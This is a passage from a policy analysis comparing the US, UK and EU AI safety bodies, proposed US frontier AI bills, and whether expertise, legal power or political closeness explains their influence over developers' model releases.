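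The AI Security and Innovation Act would change the least. The House science committee considered it in June, and a House rule kept lawmakers from authorising more than $20 million. Transformer reports that the bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it more powers. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Energy Department, because the Commerce Department's task of promoting growth could conflict with safety. The Energy Department has national security experience and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

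The Great American AI Act, a much larger draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would make developers hire auditors licensed by the centre. The centre could then gain influence without testing every model itself. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary would appoint the centre's director, so the act would not in itself protect a director whom the administration disliked.

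The draft would also cover only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so a small company with a dangerous model could escape it. The draft's biggest political problem was that it would override many state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal plan yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good.

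Obernolte and Trahan developed part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced with four other members on 23 July (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The original version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models (Foundation for American Innovation, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*). Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally backed it.

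The newer bills go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval for each advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as formalising the Trump administration's current approach. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and one Republican, would have government staff test models before a company used them internally, a stage of development that the EU's research exemption may protect. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

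Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. Eighteen months is a long time in AI development. OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra between spring and September 2026.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Hashim (2026) considers much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim argues that the bill might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

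A body with the power to block releases also needs enough testers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) notes that, under a similar proposal, a legal check on releases would be effective only as far as the American centre could keep up with new models. Suppose five developers each finish a model every two months, and the centre can assess two models a month. After a year it would have a backlog of six models, and a new model would wait three months to be tested. Officials would have to delay safe models, approve some without a proper test or hire more staff.

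*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that 11 AI bills in Congress had left committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, which may help the stronger proposals, but President Trump could still veto them.

Britain has no law that lets UK AISI demand a model or stop a release. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the institute still depends on agreements with them. A British law could require early access from any developer that sells in Britain, though it could not easily overcome an American order forbidding the developer to share the model.

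### Expertise, legal power and political closeness

The budget differences in the table explain little about influence by themselves. By Transformer's count, UK AISI had almost six times the American centre's funding in 2026, but OpenAI has fixed faults that each of them found. Three other explanations are more promising.

Expertise is the best explanation for the repairs. OpenAI acted on reports from both CAISI and UK AISI, although neither could order it to. A developer has good reason to listen to someone who has just broken into its product. A larger team can break in more often, so money and staff still matter indirectly.

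But expertise does not explain the release decisions well. UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 did not delay the launch, while Amazon's apparently milder finding led to the model's withdrawal. UK AISI's reported loss of early access in September is also hard to explain by expertise, since its researchers had not become less skilled.

Legal power explains the withdrawal of Fable 5 better than money or staff does, because Anthropic switched the model off even though it disputed the US government's technical case. GPT-5.6 supports this explanation less clearly. OpenAI limited that model's release after a request with no legal force, though the threat of legal power may have been enough to persuade it.

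The EU AI Office is the main case against this explanation. It has much more formal power than UK AISI but no known effect on a release, though four months is a short time and UK AISI also had little to show in its first few months. The American centre also fits the explanation poorly. It belongs to the department that ordered the withdrawal, but legal power helped the officials who held it more than the centre's testers, whose work seems to have had little influence on that decision.

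Closeness to political leaders explains how those officials came to act. Amazon's chief executive could take a concern straight to the Treasury Secretary, while the American centre had only a marginal role in the discussion. Closeness also seems to help UK AISI within Britain. Transformer reports that its work contributes to regulation and that it works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

However, no American company is known to have delayed a release because of the institute's ties to the prime minister. Those ties also don't explain why OpenAI fixed jailbreaks, since its engineers could see for themselves that the attacks worked. Influence seems to depend more on which government a body is close to than on closeness itself.

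A mixture of causes therefore fits best. Expertise seems to lead to repairs and legal power to changes in releases, while closeness helps determine when officials use that power. This account is plausible, but its flexibility is a reason for suspicion, because almost any three cases can be explained by assigning a different cause to each kind of effect.

### Why so few cases prove little

Suppose a researcher ranks the British, American and EU bodies by influence, and then by legal power. Three bodies can be ranked in six orders, so two unrelated rankings would be identical one time in six. If the researcher also ranked them by money and staff, and all three factors were unrelated to influence and to each other, at least one ranking would match the influence ranking by chance about 42% of the time (1 − (5/6)³ ≈ 0.42).

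A perfect match across all eight bodies would be much stronger evidence, because the probability of getting one by chance is only 1 in 40,320. But we lack the facts needed to rank the five smaller institutes, and many of them may never have tried to change a release. Canada's mainly funds research and Japan's mainly writes guidance, so a lack of influence on releases would be weak evidence about their competence.

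Most leading developers are American, so if CAISI eventually affects more releases than UK AISI, the reason could be where the developers are based. A comparison using Mistral, which is French, or London-based Google DeepMind would help test this, but two companies are a small sample.

The possible causes also tend to occur together. A prime minister who worries about AI may give an institute more money, listen to its staff and press companies to cooperate. Good researchers then want to work there, partly for the money and partly because people listen. If every well-staffed institute also had the attention of its country's leader, comparing even a hundred countries would not show whether the staff or the attention mattered.

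An institute's influence may lead to the access and funding that seem to explain it. Developers may give more access to an institute that has already helped them, and ministers may protect the budget of one that foreign governments admire. UK AISI's strong funding could therefore be a cause of its influence, a result of it, or both.

### What would separate the explanations

Watching one body while only one of its advantages changes would be more informative. The AI Office may already be such a case. It found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient, then made formal demands with much the same staff. If the compulsory answers contain important facts that the voluntary ones left out, legal power is probably the reason. The Commission could publish a short comparison of the two without revealing trade secrets.

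The office's first order to change a model would be stronger evidence, especially if the developer had already refused the same request from UK AISI. A later launch in Europe than in America would be weaker evidence, because companies also delay European launches over privacy, copyright or competition law. The Commission can also act against AI products under other laws, as it did in January 2026 when it opened an investigation of X over its chatbot Grok under the Digital Services Act (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

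CAISSI could show whether money and staff matter. If Congress granted the requested $27 million but no new powers, and developers then began to credit the centre with many more repairs, the extra resources would be the most likely reason. The centre has gained no new money or legal powers so far, so if its effect on releases suddenly increased after its reported move towards the White House, that would suggest that access to senior officials matters. If the money and the move took effect at the same time, it would be hard to tell which had caused the change.

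The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay could help researchers measure the effects of staff and legal power separately, whatever its risks for safety. The centre might gain staff during that period and its main powers only at the end. However, developers might start to comply early, as several did by signing the EU's code, so part of the law's effect would appear before those powers began.

Developers could supply better evidence than any of these comparisons by recording, for each serious fault, who reported it, how severe it was, when they fixed it and whether they delayed a release. If OpenAI repaired equally serious faults just as quickly for a private security firm as for UK AISI, the institute's place in government would appear to give it little influence beyond what its expertise provides. If reports from a body with legal power led to faster repairs or later releases, that would be good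 evidence that the power mattered.
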